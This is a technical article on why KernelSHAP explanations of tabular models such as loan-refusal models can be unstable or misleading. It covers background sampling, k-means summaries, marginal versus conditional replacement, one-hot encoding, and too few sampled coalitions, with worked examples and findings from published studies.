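Rare rows matter most when the model reacts strongly to them. In Merrick and Taly's Adult Income example, capital gains had an average score of −0.03, almost all of which came from the 4.4% of background rows that produced a score of about −0.70. A random sample of 100 rows would contain four or five of these on average, but one or eight would not be surprising. Each one moves the average by 0.007, so it could easily fall between −0.01 and −0.06. About four in ten samples of 20 rows would contain none.

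### Small differences that reorder the features

Sampling noise does the most harm when two features have similar scores, because a small change is then enough to swap them.

Suppose half of the lender's other applicants are (0, 0, 1), with long employment and the postcode flag, and half are (1, 0, 0), with short employment and no flag. Against this group, our applicant's exact score is 0.2 for each of the three features. If a share s of the sampled rows has the flag, short employment scores 0.4s, existing debt 0.2 and the flag 0.4(1 − s). With 52 flagged rows out of 100, the scores are (0.208, 0.2, 0.192), and short employment comes first. With 48, they are (0.192, 0.2, 0.208), and the postcode comes first. Random sampling can easily produce either split, and the split determines whether a refusal letter gives short employment or the postcode as the main reason.

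Adding background rows can't fix the order here, because the features are tied in the whole group. If 55% of the group had the flag, short employment would have the larger Shapley value in the whole group, at 0.22 compared with 0.18 for the postcode. About 13% of 100-row samples would still put the postcode first, but almost no 1,600-row samples would.

People often measure the difference between two explanations by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between scores. The explanations from the two samples above are only 0.023 apart, yet they give different main reasons. Our applicant's scores are (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) when 50% of the background has the flag and (0.38, 0.2, 0.02) when 90% does. These are five times as far apart but rank the features in the same order. An auditor who checks only the distance between runs can therefore miss a change of main reason.

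### What k-means puts in place of the rows

k-means is an algorithm that divides rows into k clusters of similar rows. The shap library offers it for summarising a background. Each cluster contributes one row, its centroid, which is the average of the cluster's members, and KernelSHAP weights the centroid by the number of members.

An average of yes-or-no values is usually a fraction, so the function rounds it. According to the documentation for *interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans*, a GPU version that follows shap's own code, the default is to move each coordinate of a centroid to the nearest value that occurs in that column. Hwang and colleagues describe the same rounding in their experiments and note that the resulting row may not exist in the data.

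For a yes-or-no feature, rounding amounts to a majority vote within each cluster, and a minority value survives only if it has a majority somewhere. Suppose the lender's background consists of 50% (0, 1, 1), 40% (0, 0, 1) and 10% (0, 0, 0). With k = 2, the best clustering puts the second and third groups together. Their centroid is (0, 0, 0.8), which rounds to (0, 0, 1), so everyone in the summary has the flag:

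| Background | Base value | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Two rounded centroids | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The postcode's score is now exactly zero. A random sample might also miss the unflagged rows, but another draw would probably include some. k-means would give the same zero every time it produced this clustering.

Turning off the rounding would give the right scores here only because the lender's formula is linear in the flag when the other columns stay fixed. In general, the output at an average input isn't the average of the outputs. A decision tree, for example, has to send a flag of 0.8 down either the "yes" or the "no" branch.

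Averaging can also produce invalid values for categories stored as integer codes. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, therefore explained income predictions against 40 real training rows instead of a k-means summary. The model's preprocessing would treat a centroid with a fractional occupation code as a person with no occupation. The default rounding prevents fractional codes, so this objection seems to apply only when rounding is switched off.

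A rounded category code can still be wrong. If 1 stands for clerk, 2 for farmer and 3 for surgeon, a cluster that is half clerks and half surgeons has an average code of 2, so the summary contains a farmer. The code is valid and the person looks plausible, so a check for impossible values wouldn't find the mistake. Codes also distort the clustering, since k-means treats a clerk as closer to a farmer than to a surgeon. Unless someone rescales it first, a column in dollars also distorts the clustering by outweighing every yes-or-no flag in the distances k-means calculates between rows.

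Hwang and colleagues note that KernelSHAP weights each centroid by the size of its cluster, but the permutation explainer, another method in the shap library, receives the same centroids without weights. A cluster of five unusual people then counts as much as a cluster of five thousand.

### Five explanations of every prediction

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, by Hwang and colleagues, measures how much these choices matter on real data. It uses four tabular datasets: German Credit (988 people, 16 features), Diabetes (392 people, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). The models trained on each dataset are a decision tree, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) and two neural networks, one of which is an FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data.

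Hwang and colleagues then hold the trained model fixed and explain every prediction in a test set five times, each time with a new random seed for the background. They use 100 background rows because SHAP tutorials commonly do. The five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare for each prediction.

They built the backgrounds using random sampling, k-means, equal random samples from five bands of predicted risk, and Compress Then Explain, which Baniecki and colleagues published in 2025. Compress Then Explain selects real rows by kernel thinning, which repeatedly splits the data into halves that are as similar as possible according to a similarity function called a kernel. Kernel thinning then keeps one of the resulting small sets and improves it by exchanging rows. The aim is a set of exactly K rows that represents the full data better than K random ones. The selection can depend on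 a random seed, so it can also vary between runs.

For the FT-Transformer, the two runs in a pair named different leading features this often:

| Dataset | Random rows | Compress Then Explain |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs disagreed on the leading feature for 67.7% of borrowers when the background rows were chosen at random, and for 62.0% with Compress Then Explain. That improvement is far too small to make a single explanation trustworthy, and on the two smaller datasets Compress Then Explain was slightly less stable than random sampling. One possible reason is that its kernel thinning matches the distribution of the inputs, while the scores depend on how the model responds to them.

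The coalition budget was 1,024, or the total number of coalitions if that was smaller, so it covered every coalition for the three datasets with ten features or fewer. Give Me Some Credit is one of these, so coalition sampling can't explain the differences in its results. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, so its results mix noise from the background with noise from coalition sampling. The seed that should control the coalition sampling has no effect in this setting.

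In one extreme case from German Credit, the model gave an applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs agreed on the three most important features. The loan amount's score ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank from first to sixth. The median applicant in the dataset had a more stable explanation, with three features that were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Still, the extreme case shows that a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones for several kinds of model.

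Euclidean distance showed almost none of this. Hwang and colleagues compared the distance between runs with the distance they would expect if a total score of 0.4 were divided among the features partly at random. The share of pairs of runs whose distance exceeded this reference rounded to zero for every dataset and model. Yet with random backgrounds and the FT-Transformer, the set of top three features differed in 24% of pairs on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

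The distance reference is lenient. For ten features, the formula gives it a minimum of about 0.125, and the total of 0.4 is the same for every dataset. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit ran into serious arrears, so most scores there are probably too small to reach such a distance even if their order changed completely. The test for the top three is stricter, because changing one member is enough to exceed its reference. Some of those changes only swap the third and fourth features. The figures for the leading feature don't have this weakness and are the better evidence.

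### Steady scores that are far from the full data

k-means looked best in the comparison between runs. To see whether its scores were also right, Hwang and colleagues computed a reference with the entire training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the k-means scores were on average 0.026 to 0.051 away from it, depending on the model. Random samples were 0.006 to 0.010 away, so k-means was roughly three to eight times further off. Between 78% and 90% of the k-means explanations had a different top three from the reference.

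For the neural networks, part of this distance may arise because the sampled and reference explanations came from separate runs. In both runs, the scores plus the base value should equal the same prediction, but the two totals differed by up to 0.216 for the FT-Transformer on this dataset. The decision tree didn't have this problem, and its result is among the worst. Its top three features differed from the reference in 89% of k-means explanations, against 6% with random rows and 16% with Compress Then Explain. A tree's output jumps at its thresholds, which may make it especially sensitive to rows moved to the centre of a cluster.

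Geada and colleagues, however, explained a random forest's house-price predictions on the California Housing data using 100 random rows, 100 k-means centroids and all 16,512 training rows, and the three explanations looked highly similar. They judged this from a chart for one dataset and reported no distances or changes in rank. Hwang and colleagues' reference covers only the Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit datasets, and k-means wasn't further from it in every configuration. The error evidently depends on the data and the model, so a user who relies on k-means needs to compare it with real rows at least once. Repeating k-means can't replace this comparison, because its runs can agree closely on scores that are far from those computed with the full background.

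The TrustyAI toolkit also offers a third kind of background, which deliberately changes the output that predictions are compared with. The user chooses a reference output, such as the lowest house price in the data. The toolkit finds training rows with outputs near it, then generates altered copies that the model maps to approximately that value. In the California Housing test, almost every score became positive because nearly any house costs more than the cheapest one. The scores have a clear meaning relative to the chosen output, as they do with Hentschel's selection of rows near the average prediction. But the procedure does not ensure that TrustyAI's generated rows represent the population.

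### More rows, and the noise from retraining

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of deep learning models became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. Hwang and colleagues widened the range to between 25 and 1,600 rows. On Give Me Some Credit, with random rows and the FT-Transformer, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% at 100 rows to 19% at 1,600. Under the √K rule, the errors in the scores should have shrunk to a quarter, so the ranking improved more slowly than the scores. Stability didn't improve with every increase in between.

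Using the full training set as the background removes the sampling of rows. On Diabetes, with all 313 training rows and every coalition, the disagreement rounded to zero. On German Credit, with all 790 rows, the top three features for the neural networks still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs, except under k-means. The background no longer varied, which suggests that the coalition sampling caused the remaining disagreement.

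An auditor might ask whether the choice of background matters when training the model is a larger source of instability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared the two for a neural network with 30 features. They first explained one trained network 20 times with different random backgrounds, then trained 20 networks with different seeds. They counted how often each pair of features switched order of importance, and in most of the paper they call a pair unstable if it switches more than 10% of the time.

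| What varied | Unstable pairs (of 435) | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background of 50 rows | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| Background of 200 rows | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| The trained network | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

A tumour's perimeter and area, two nearly interchangeable measures of its size, swapped places in 40% of the retrained networks but never when only the background changed. When two features carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies more on the first, and the next run one that relies more on the second, with equally good predictions.

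Caraker and colleagues conclude that the effect of retraining is about eight times as large as KernelSHAP's noise, and that 50 background rows are adequate for detecting instability between models. I don't think this ratio carries over to individual decisions. Their paper ranks features by overall importance, typically the average absolute score over many predictions, and averaging removes much of the noise that remains in a single applicant's explanation. Thirty features form about a billion coalitions, so the runs with a fixed network probably also include some noise from sampling them.

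Hwang and colleagues compared the same two sources of disagreement for individual predictions. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes. The explainer caused more on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, which each have about 45,000 people. The eight-to-one ratio also came from a small dataset, the tumour data, so the two papers may not conflict.

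If the main reason for a refusal changes after the lender retrains its model, an auditor can't conclude from the change alone that either explanation is wrong, because each may be faithful to its own model. But retraining can't account for two contradictory explanations of the same decision by the same model.

### Rows that the library drops by itself

A user can also end up with a small background without choosing one. The shap library fills in absent features through components called maskers. According to the SHAP documentation, the Independent masker for tabular data uses at most 100 background rows by default. If it receives more, it uses a random sample of them. The user can raise the limit with the max_samples parameter.

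Since version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, the SHAP library has logged a message when it sub-samples background data (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). The notes don't list which explainers this affects, but an earlier proposal for the change, discussed on GitHub, dealt with the two maskers that have a max_samples setting. The message therefore most likely applies to explainers that use these maskers, such as the permutation explainer.

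KernelExplainer, the SHAP library's class for KernelSHAP, appears to use every row of the background it is given. This is consistent with older SHAP documentation, which says that a related class, SamplingExplainer, can take a whole large training set, unlike KernelExplainer, because it only draws samples from it. Passing 1,000 rows to KernelExplainer should therefore result in a background of 1,000 rows and a long run time. One can check this by comparing the explainer's expected value with the model's average output over all the supplied rows. If the two differ by more than rounding, the explainer has used something other than the supplied rows with equal weights.

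Even for explainers that do sub-sample, the absence of a message is weak evidence that the full background was used. The library logs the message at the INFO level, which Python hides by default. In the GitHub discussion, a reviewer preferred INFO to a warning because too many messages could annoy most users.

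## Background values that create impossible inputs

When KernelSHAP mixes the instance's values with those of a background row, the result may describe an impossible person, even if the background row describes a real one. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old loan applicant whose record includes the life stage "middle". If a coalition keeps only the age and the other values come from a 63-year-old, the model receives a record of a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

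KernelSHAP takes all the replacement values from the same background row, so they are consistent with one another, but they may be incompatible with the values that the coalition keeps. This doesn't matter when features are independent, because every mixture could then occur in the data. Few real datasets have independent features.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Researchers call KernelSHAP's usual rule marginal, or interventional, replacement. Its coalition value is

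v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where x_S stands for the instance's values of the features in S, and X_rest for the other features, drawn from the background without regard to x_S. Conditional, or observational, replacement draws them only from cases that share the kept values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

For the 35-year-old, marginal replacement draws the life stage from people of all ages, while conditional replacement draws it from other 35-year-olds. Lundberg and Lee's original definition is the conditional version, which their software approximates with the marginal one. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree when the features are independent and otherwise give different Shapley values.

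Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with two yes-or-no features. The model is f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Half of the background rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the instance (1, 1), the coalition values are:

| Coalition | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {x₁} | 1 | 1 |
| {x₂} | 0.5 | 1 |
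| {x₁, x₂} | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional replacement give different values only for the coalition that keeps just x₂. Marginal replacement takes x₁ from all the rows, so half of the time it runs the model on (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. Conditional replacement takes x₁ only from rows with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is also 1.

With marginal values, x₂ adds nothing whether it comes first or second, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. With conditional values, x₂ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Averaging these gives x₂ a score of 0.25, the same as x₁, although the model never uses x₂.

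### Models that differ only on impossible inputs

The models f = x₁ and g = x₁ + x₂·(1 − x₁) agree on every input that can occur, because x₂ still always equals x₁ and both models return 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). But for the instance (1, 1) and the single reference row (0, 0), the marginal scores are (1, 0) for f and (0.5, 0.5) for g. The scores differ only because f returns 0 and g returns 1 for the impossible input (0, 1).

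Conditional replacement can't use this single reference, because it contains no row with x₁ = 1. With the half-and-half background from the first example, both models get conditional scores of (0.25, 0.25).

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where two columns record the same quantity in different units, so that x₁ = 2·x₂. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ then both equal 21x₂. If both columns have a mean of zero, the marginal scores for the input (2, 1) are (20, 1) for the first model and (2, 19) for the second.

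A lender could use this to hide a feature. Suppose its data include a fourth column, D, for the branch that handles the application. One branch handles all the flagged postcodes, so D always equals the flag C. The lender now writes D instead of C in its formula:

f = 0.1 + 0.2·B + 0.4·A·D

Every applicant gets the same refusal score as before. Suppose also that half of all applicants have short employment, half have existing debt and half have the flag, independently of one another. For our applicant, who has all the marks, the exact scores are:

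| Formula and replacement | Short employment (A) | Existing debt (B) | Postcode flag (C) | Branch (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses C, marginal | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Uses D, marginal | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Either formula, conditional | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

After the rewrite, the flag's marginal score is zero for any background, but people from flagged postcodes fare just as badly as before.

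In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) produced the same effect in a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the overall marginal score for sex fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores.

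Someone can also do this deliberately and far more thoroughly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq et al., 2023) describes earlier work on models that rely solely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs. In that work, researchers removed all the credit the feature would have received by changing only what the models return for unrealistic inputs.

### The case for marginal replacement

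Janzing and colleagues nevertheless think marginal replacement is the right definition. They distinguish a person's features from the numbers someone enters into a program. No 35-year-old is in the "older" life stage, but the program still returns an output for this combination, and that output is a fact about the program.

Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. In the first example, anyone who observes that x₂ is 1 learns that x₁ is also 1, so they expect a higher output. But setting x₂ to 1 while leaving x₁ alone doesn't change the output. They argue that an input's contribution is the effect of setting it while the other inputs keep their usual distribution. On this view, the approximation in Lundberg and Lee's software was correct, and replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional values makes the explanations worse.

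Marginal scores, unlike conditional scores, also satisfy Merrick and Taly's guarantee that an unused feature scores zero. The flag's conditional score is 0.067 whether the lender's formula contains the postcode or the branch.

The paper's experiments add less support than its argument does. Janzing and colleagues computed marginal and conditional scores for linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They measured each score's error as its distance from the feature's coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, and the marginal scores had smaller errors. But for a linear model that product is the exact marginal Shapley value, so the conditional scores were bound to do worse.

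### The case for modelling dependence

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, ask what prediction we should expect if we know only some of a person's feature values. The best answer, measured by average squared error, is the conditional expectation. Someone who knows only that an applicant is 35 would never guess that the life stage is "older", so an explanation that averages over that combination misrepresents what the age tells us.

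Aas and colleagues keep KernelSHAP's regression and change only the coalition values. One variant fits a multivariate normal distribution to the data and computes the conditional distributions from it by formula. Another uses a Gaussian copula, which models the dependence between features as normal but keeps each feature's own distribution. A third doesn't assume normality and weights the training rows by how close they are to the kept values. Close matches become rare as a coalition keeps more features, so they also tried using weighted rows for coalitions of up to three features and a fitted distribution for larger ones.

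In a simulation with ten skewed features, the mean absolute error was 1.18 for ordinary KernelSHAP and 0.20 for the best combination. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the variants beat ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. However, Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from the exact conditional values, which favours the conditional definition, just as the tests by Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal one. Neither set of tests can settle which definition is the better target.

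Frye and colleagues designed a test whose correct answer doesn't depend on either definition. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden yes-or-no value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features show the opposite value. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the first five features. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest, while far fewer failed with conditional replacement.

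This is good evidence that impossible inputs can ruin an explanation, but the setting is close to a worst case for marginal replacement. The model's only task is to detect broken correlations, and marginal replacement breaks correlations in normal points too, which creates new outliers. Frye and colleagues also knew the true distribution because they had defined it themselves.

### What a conditional estimate can get wrong

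With real data, the conditional distribution has to be estimated. As Zhao and colleagues remark, a bank is unlikely to have even one other customer with exactly the same credit score and income. In their example, the model is f = 10·x₂, and the two features are independent with a mean of zero. One of the 100 observed rows is an outlier, (5, 1), whose prediction is 10. The coalition value for x₁ alone is estimated as the average prediction over all rows with x₁ = 5. The outlier is the only such row, so the average is 10 when it should be 0. As a result, x₁ gets a score of about 5, half of the prediction, although the model doesn't use it and it is independent of x₂.

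Assuming a smooth distribution avoids this error, but the assumption may be wrong, and more data won't correct it. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two errors. A conditional explanation therefore depends on a second statistical model, which an auditor also needs to check.

Correct conditional scores can still surprise people. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received conditional credit although the model didn't use it, and the other features' scores shrank. The scores thus depended on which columns the explanation included.

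*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) proposes a third definition, in which setting one feature also changes the features it causes. For f = x₁, the scores are (0.5, 0) if x₁ causes x₂, and (0.25, 0.25) if x₂ causes x₁. This definition would suit many questions about people better than the other two, but the user has to know which features cause which.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. They recommend marginal scores, which are "true to the model", for a refused loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model works. Conditional scores, which are "true to the data", better suit a biologist who is looking for genes that affect a drug's action and cares little about one particular model.

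They tested the first case with a logistic regression that predicts defaults on Lending Club loans. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is largely a matter of arithmetic, since in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its mean. An applicant would still want to know that change, provided they can change one feature without changing the others.

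For the second case, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model with an L1 penalty that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the rest zero weight. Marginal scores credit only the genes the lasso kept, while conditional scores spread the credit over the group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the true 40.

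But Chen and colleagues found that an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features during training, did about as well with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. So even a user who wants to learn about the world may do better to change the model than the explanation.

An audit for discrimination can involve both cases. Marginal scores suit checking whether the formula contains the postcode, since that depends only on the model. Whether the lender treats people from flagged postcodes worse, by whatever route, also depends on the data. Chen and colleagues suggest conditional scores for detecting indirect dependence on an excluded feature, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find the feature standing in for it.

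### Categories split over several columns

Many models can't use a category such as "clerk" directly, so modellers give each possible category its own yes-or-no column. In this one-hot encoding, exactly one column is 1. KernelSHAP treats the columns as separate features and can replace the value in one without replacing the others.

Suppose three columns stand for clerk, farmer and surgeon, and we explain a clerk, (1, 0, 0), against a background farmer, (0, 1, 0). A coalition that keeps only the clerk column produces (1, 1, 0), a clerk who is also a farmer. A coalition that keeps only the farmer column produces (0, 0, 0), a person with no occupation. Four of the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones produce one of these two rows.

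A decision tree still returns an output for these impossible inputs. For example, a tree might return 0.1 if the farmer column is 1, otherwise 0.3 if the clerk column is 1, and otherwise 0.9. Among real people, only surgeons get 0.9. The tree gives the clerk-farmer the same output as a farmer, and the person with no occupation the same output as a surgeon. The exact marginal scores are −0.3 for the clerk column, 0.5 for the farmer column and 0 for the surgeon column. Being a clerk appears to lower the output, but this tree gives clerks a higher output than farmers.

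Masking the original feature fixes this. The user can give KernelSHAP a function that takes occupation as a single column, encodes it and then runs the model. Each coalition then either keeps "clerk" or replaces it with "farmer", and occupation gets one score of 0.2. This works only if the background contains real categories, and k-means centroids may not contain them.

Adding up the three column scores also gives 0.2 here, but only because the clerk and the farmer differ in nothing else. When other features also differ and interact with occupation, the impossible rows can distort those features' scores too, and adding up the columns doesn't correct that. Masking the original feature still can't prevent impossible combinations of different features, such as a surgeon aged 15.

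### Enforcing known relations

RelShap, a method by Lee and colleagues, removes combinations that break known rules, without estimating a full conditional distribution. It looks for these rules in the database's structure, the query that produced the training table and the data. Under some rules, one column determines another, as age determines life stage. Others limit values, such as the currencies allowed in a region, or forbid combinations, such as two occupations at once. The user reviews the rules before the method applies them.

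If a coalition keeps the age of 35, RelShap sets the life stage to "middle" and takes the remaining values from the background as usual. For the applicant in the opening example, ordinary KernelSHAP gave life stage a score of 0.23, the highest of any feature. RelShap gave it zero and ranked age first. Lee and colleagues calculated both sets of scores from every coalition and every background row, so sampling did not cause the difference.

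Lee and colleagues also built a test in which the predictor returns 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else. When age and life stage contradict each other, the predictor adds an amount that depends on the life stage. No real applicant triggers this addition, so they consider age the feature that should rank first. Contradictions appeared in 31.8% of KernelSHAP's coalitions, compared with none for RelShap, 4.8% for conditional replacement, and 5.1% for the method of Taufiq and colleagues, which keeps only inputs that look realistic. As the added amount grew, KernelSHAP ranked life stage first more often, while RelShap always ranked age first.

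The result shows that RelShap works as designed. It doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues, who could reply that the addition is part of the formula and that a description of the formula should include it.

The main experiments covered nine datasets, four kinds of model and three ways of estimating Shapley values. On the datasets where the only rules were dependencies between columns, an average of 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one rule, depending on the estimator. When all types of rules were applied, the three leading features often changed. The average distance between the old and new top threes was 0.43, where 0 means the same three features and 1 means none in common. Lee and colleagues describe these changes as corrections, but only the synthetic tests had a known answer to compare them with, and the researchers didn't test whether people find the new explanations better. They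 also warn that a small dataset can suggest false rules, which would distort the explanations.

RelShap also loses the guarantee about unused features. In a linear model from Lee and colleagues, x₁ determines x₂, and half of the marginal score of x₂ moves to x₁ even if the coefficient of x₁ is zero. RelShap would therefore credit age with half of the effect in a model that used only life stage.

An optional mode also traces each value back to the people who have it. If only one applicant in the data is 35, keeping that age also fixes employment and total transactions at that person's values. Age alone then reproduces the entire prediction, much as the outlier did in the example by Zhao and colleagues. An auditor would do well to leave this mode off when a feature has many rare values.

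### Grouping correlated features

A simpler way to avoid many impossible inputs is to keep or replace correlated columns together and give the group one score. One-hot columns are the clearest case, but this also works for the lender's postcode flag and branch. Whichever of those two columns the formula uses, the group scores 0.15, short employment scores 0.15 and existing debt scores 0.1. The models f and g from the second worked example also become indistinguishable, as they should.

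Grouping also corrects a side effect of conditional replacement. In the lender's table, the conditional scores of the flag and the branch add up to 0.133, and short employment gets 0.167. Without the redundant branch column, location and short employment would each get 0.15, so storing the same fact twice made employment look more important.

Grouping features also reduces the computation. Aas and colleagues used 28 features from bank customers' transactions to predict mortgage default and sorted them into 12 groups by rank correlation. Twenty-eight features form about 268 million coalitions, while 12 groups masked as units would form 4,096. However, they calculated the 28 scores separately and then added them up within each group. This makes a chart easier to read, but with marginal replacement the impossible inputs have already affected the scores. For one customer, the same group was the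 strongest reason for a lower risk of default under ordinary KernelSHAP and the strongest reason for a higher risk under their own method. *groupShapley* (2021) computes Shapley values for the groups themselves.

A group score can't show which of its columns the model uses, and opposite effects within a group may cancel out. Someone also has to choose the groups. If income and occupation are in different groups, KernelSHAP can still pair a surgeon with a clerk's salary. For the lender, a group score of 0.15 shows that location raised this applicant's refusal score, but an auditor who needs to know whether the formula contains the forbidden postcode would still have to separate the two columns.

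## Too few sampled coalitions

Thirty features form more than a billion coalitions, and by default the shap library evaluates about two thousand of them, so the scores depend on which coalitions it samples. A very small sample may not determine the scores uniquely, and a larger one still leaves some random error. Neither problem is visible in the output, because the scores satisfy additivity in both cases.

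### When the sample doesn't determine the scores

Additivity fixes the sum of the d scores, which leaves d − 1 unknowns. Each coalition supplies one equation, but a coalition and its complement (all the features outside it) together supply only one independent equation.

In the loan model, for example, the scores a, b and c for short employment, existing debt and the postcode flag must sum to 0.6 against the background row (0, 0, 0). The sampled coalition {A} has the same value as the empty one, so a should be 0. Its complement {B, C} raises the output by 0.2, so b + c should be 0.2, which would make a 0.4. The best fit to these conflicting values is a = 0.2, and the sample doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 0.4 between debt and the postcode flag.

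The scores (0.2, 0.4, 0), (0.2, 0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) therefore fit equally well. A program has to stop with an error or pick one of them. If it uses the constraint to eliminate c and then takes the smallest possible a and b, it returns (0.2, 0, 0.4). If the columns are in a different order and it eliminates b instead, it returns (0.2, 0.4, 0).

Any two coalitions that aren't complements do determine the scores, but they get them wrong. There are 12 ways to choose two such coalitions:

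| Scores of A, B and C | Number of choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.2, 0.4) | 5 | {A} and {B} |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0) | 5 | {B} and {C} |
| (0, 0.6, 0) | 1 | {A} and {C} |
| (0.4, −0.2, 0.4) | 1 | {A, B} and {B, C} |

None of them gives the exact answer, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), although the average over all 12 does. Each set of scores satisfies additivity and fits its two coalition values perfectly, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the problem. According to the scores, the postcode is the main reason for the refusal when the sample contains {A} and {B}, but contributes nothing when it contains {B} and {C}.

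Even a feature that the model ignores can get a large score. Suppose the applicant's record has a fourth column, D, which the formula doesn't use, and the sample consists of {A}, {B} and {C}. The scores for A, B and C are then 0, 0.2 and 0, and D gets the remaining 0.4. A nonzero estimated score therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, as a nonzero exact score would.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, state that the regression has a unique solution only if the sampled coalitions have rank d − 1, meaning they provide d − 1 independent equations. Sampling d − 1 different coalitions doesn't guarantee this. For example, if every sampled coalition includes both income and occupation or neither, the regression can determine only the sum of their scores.

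Independent random draws can fail to reach full rank at any sample size, since every draw could be the same coalition. Covert and Lee had left open whether KernelSHAP is unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich conclude that it can't be in the strict sense, because some samples give no unique answer and its average is therefore undefined. For a small model, the risk soon becomes negligible as the number of draws grows. The six coalitions of the loan model are equally likely, so the chance that n draws fail to determine the scores is 3^(1 − n), which is a third for two draws, 1.2% for five and 0.005% for ten.

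### Captum's default of 25 samples

Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models, evaluates 25 coalitions by default, though the parameter's description in the source code gives the default as 50. Two of the 25 are always the full and the empty coalition, and the other 23 are random. Together, they can determine the scores of at most 24 features, or fewer if some of the random coalitions are repeats or complements of each other, which the code doesn't prevent.

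A table with 20 columns has 19 unknowns, so 23 draws leave very little to average out the noise. The problem is much worse for images, because Captum treats every number in the input as a feature unless the user groups them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the default gives 23 equations for 150,527 unknowns. If the solver takes the smallest coefficients that fit, two pixels that appear in exactly the same draws get the same score, even if the network ignores one of them. The resulting heat map mostly reflects the random draws.

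Captum's documentation recommends grouping the inputs into a small number of features, such as patches of an image, and its example uses 200 samples for 16 features. The defaults don't enforce either precaution. Captum also replaces missing features with zero if the user supplies no baseline, so the defaults can combine an underdetermined regression with an arbitrary baseline.

### How far the shap library's default reaches

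The shap library's default budget of 2d + 2,048 coalitions is far larger, and the library doesn't draw all of them at random. Olsen and Jullum (2024) describe the procedure in version 0.46.0 in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*. The library starts with the coalitions that contain or lack exactly one feature, then moves to those that contain or lack two, and so on. It includes all the coalitions of a given size and its complementary size if random sampling with the remaining budget would be expected to draw each of them at least once. When a pair of sizes fails this test, the library uses the rest of the budget to sample at random from that pair and all the sizes it hasn't yet reached.

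A budget large enough to cover every coalition of a given size therefore doesn't guarantee that the library will evaluate them all. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200. The library evaluates all 30 coalitions of sizes 1 and 14 and all 210 of sizes 2 and 13. The remaining budget of 960 would cover all 910 coalitions of sizes 3 and 12, but the library spreads it at random over every size from 3 to 12.

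Under this rule, the default budget gives the following coverage. The last column shows the completed sizes' share of the total regression weight.

| Features | Coalitions except empty and full | Default budget | Share covered, at most | Completed sizes | Weight of completed sizes |
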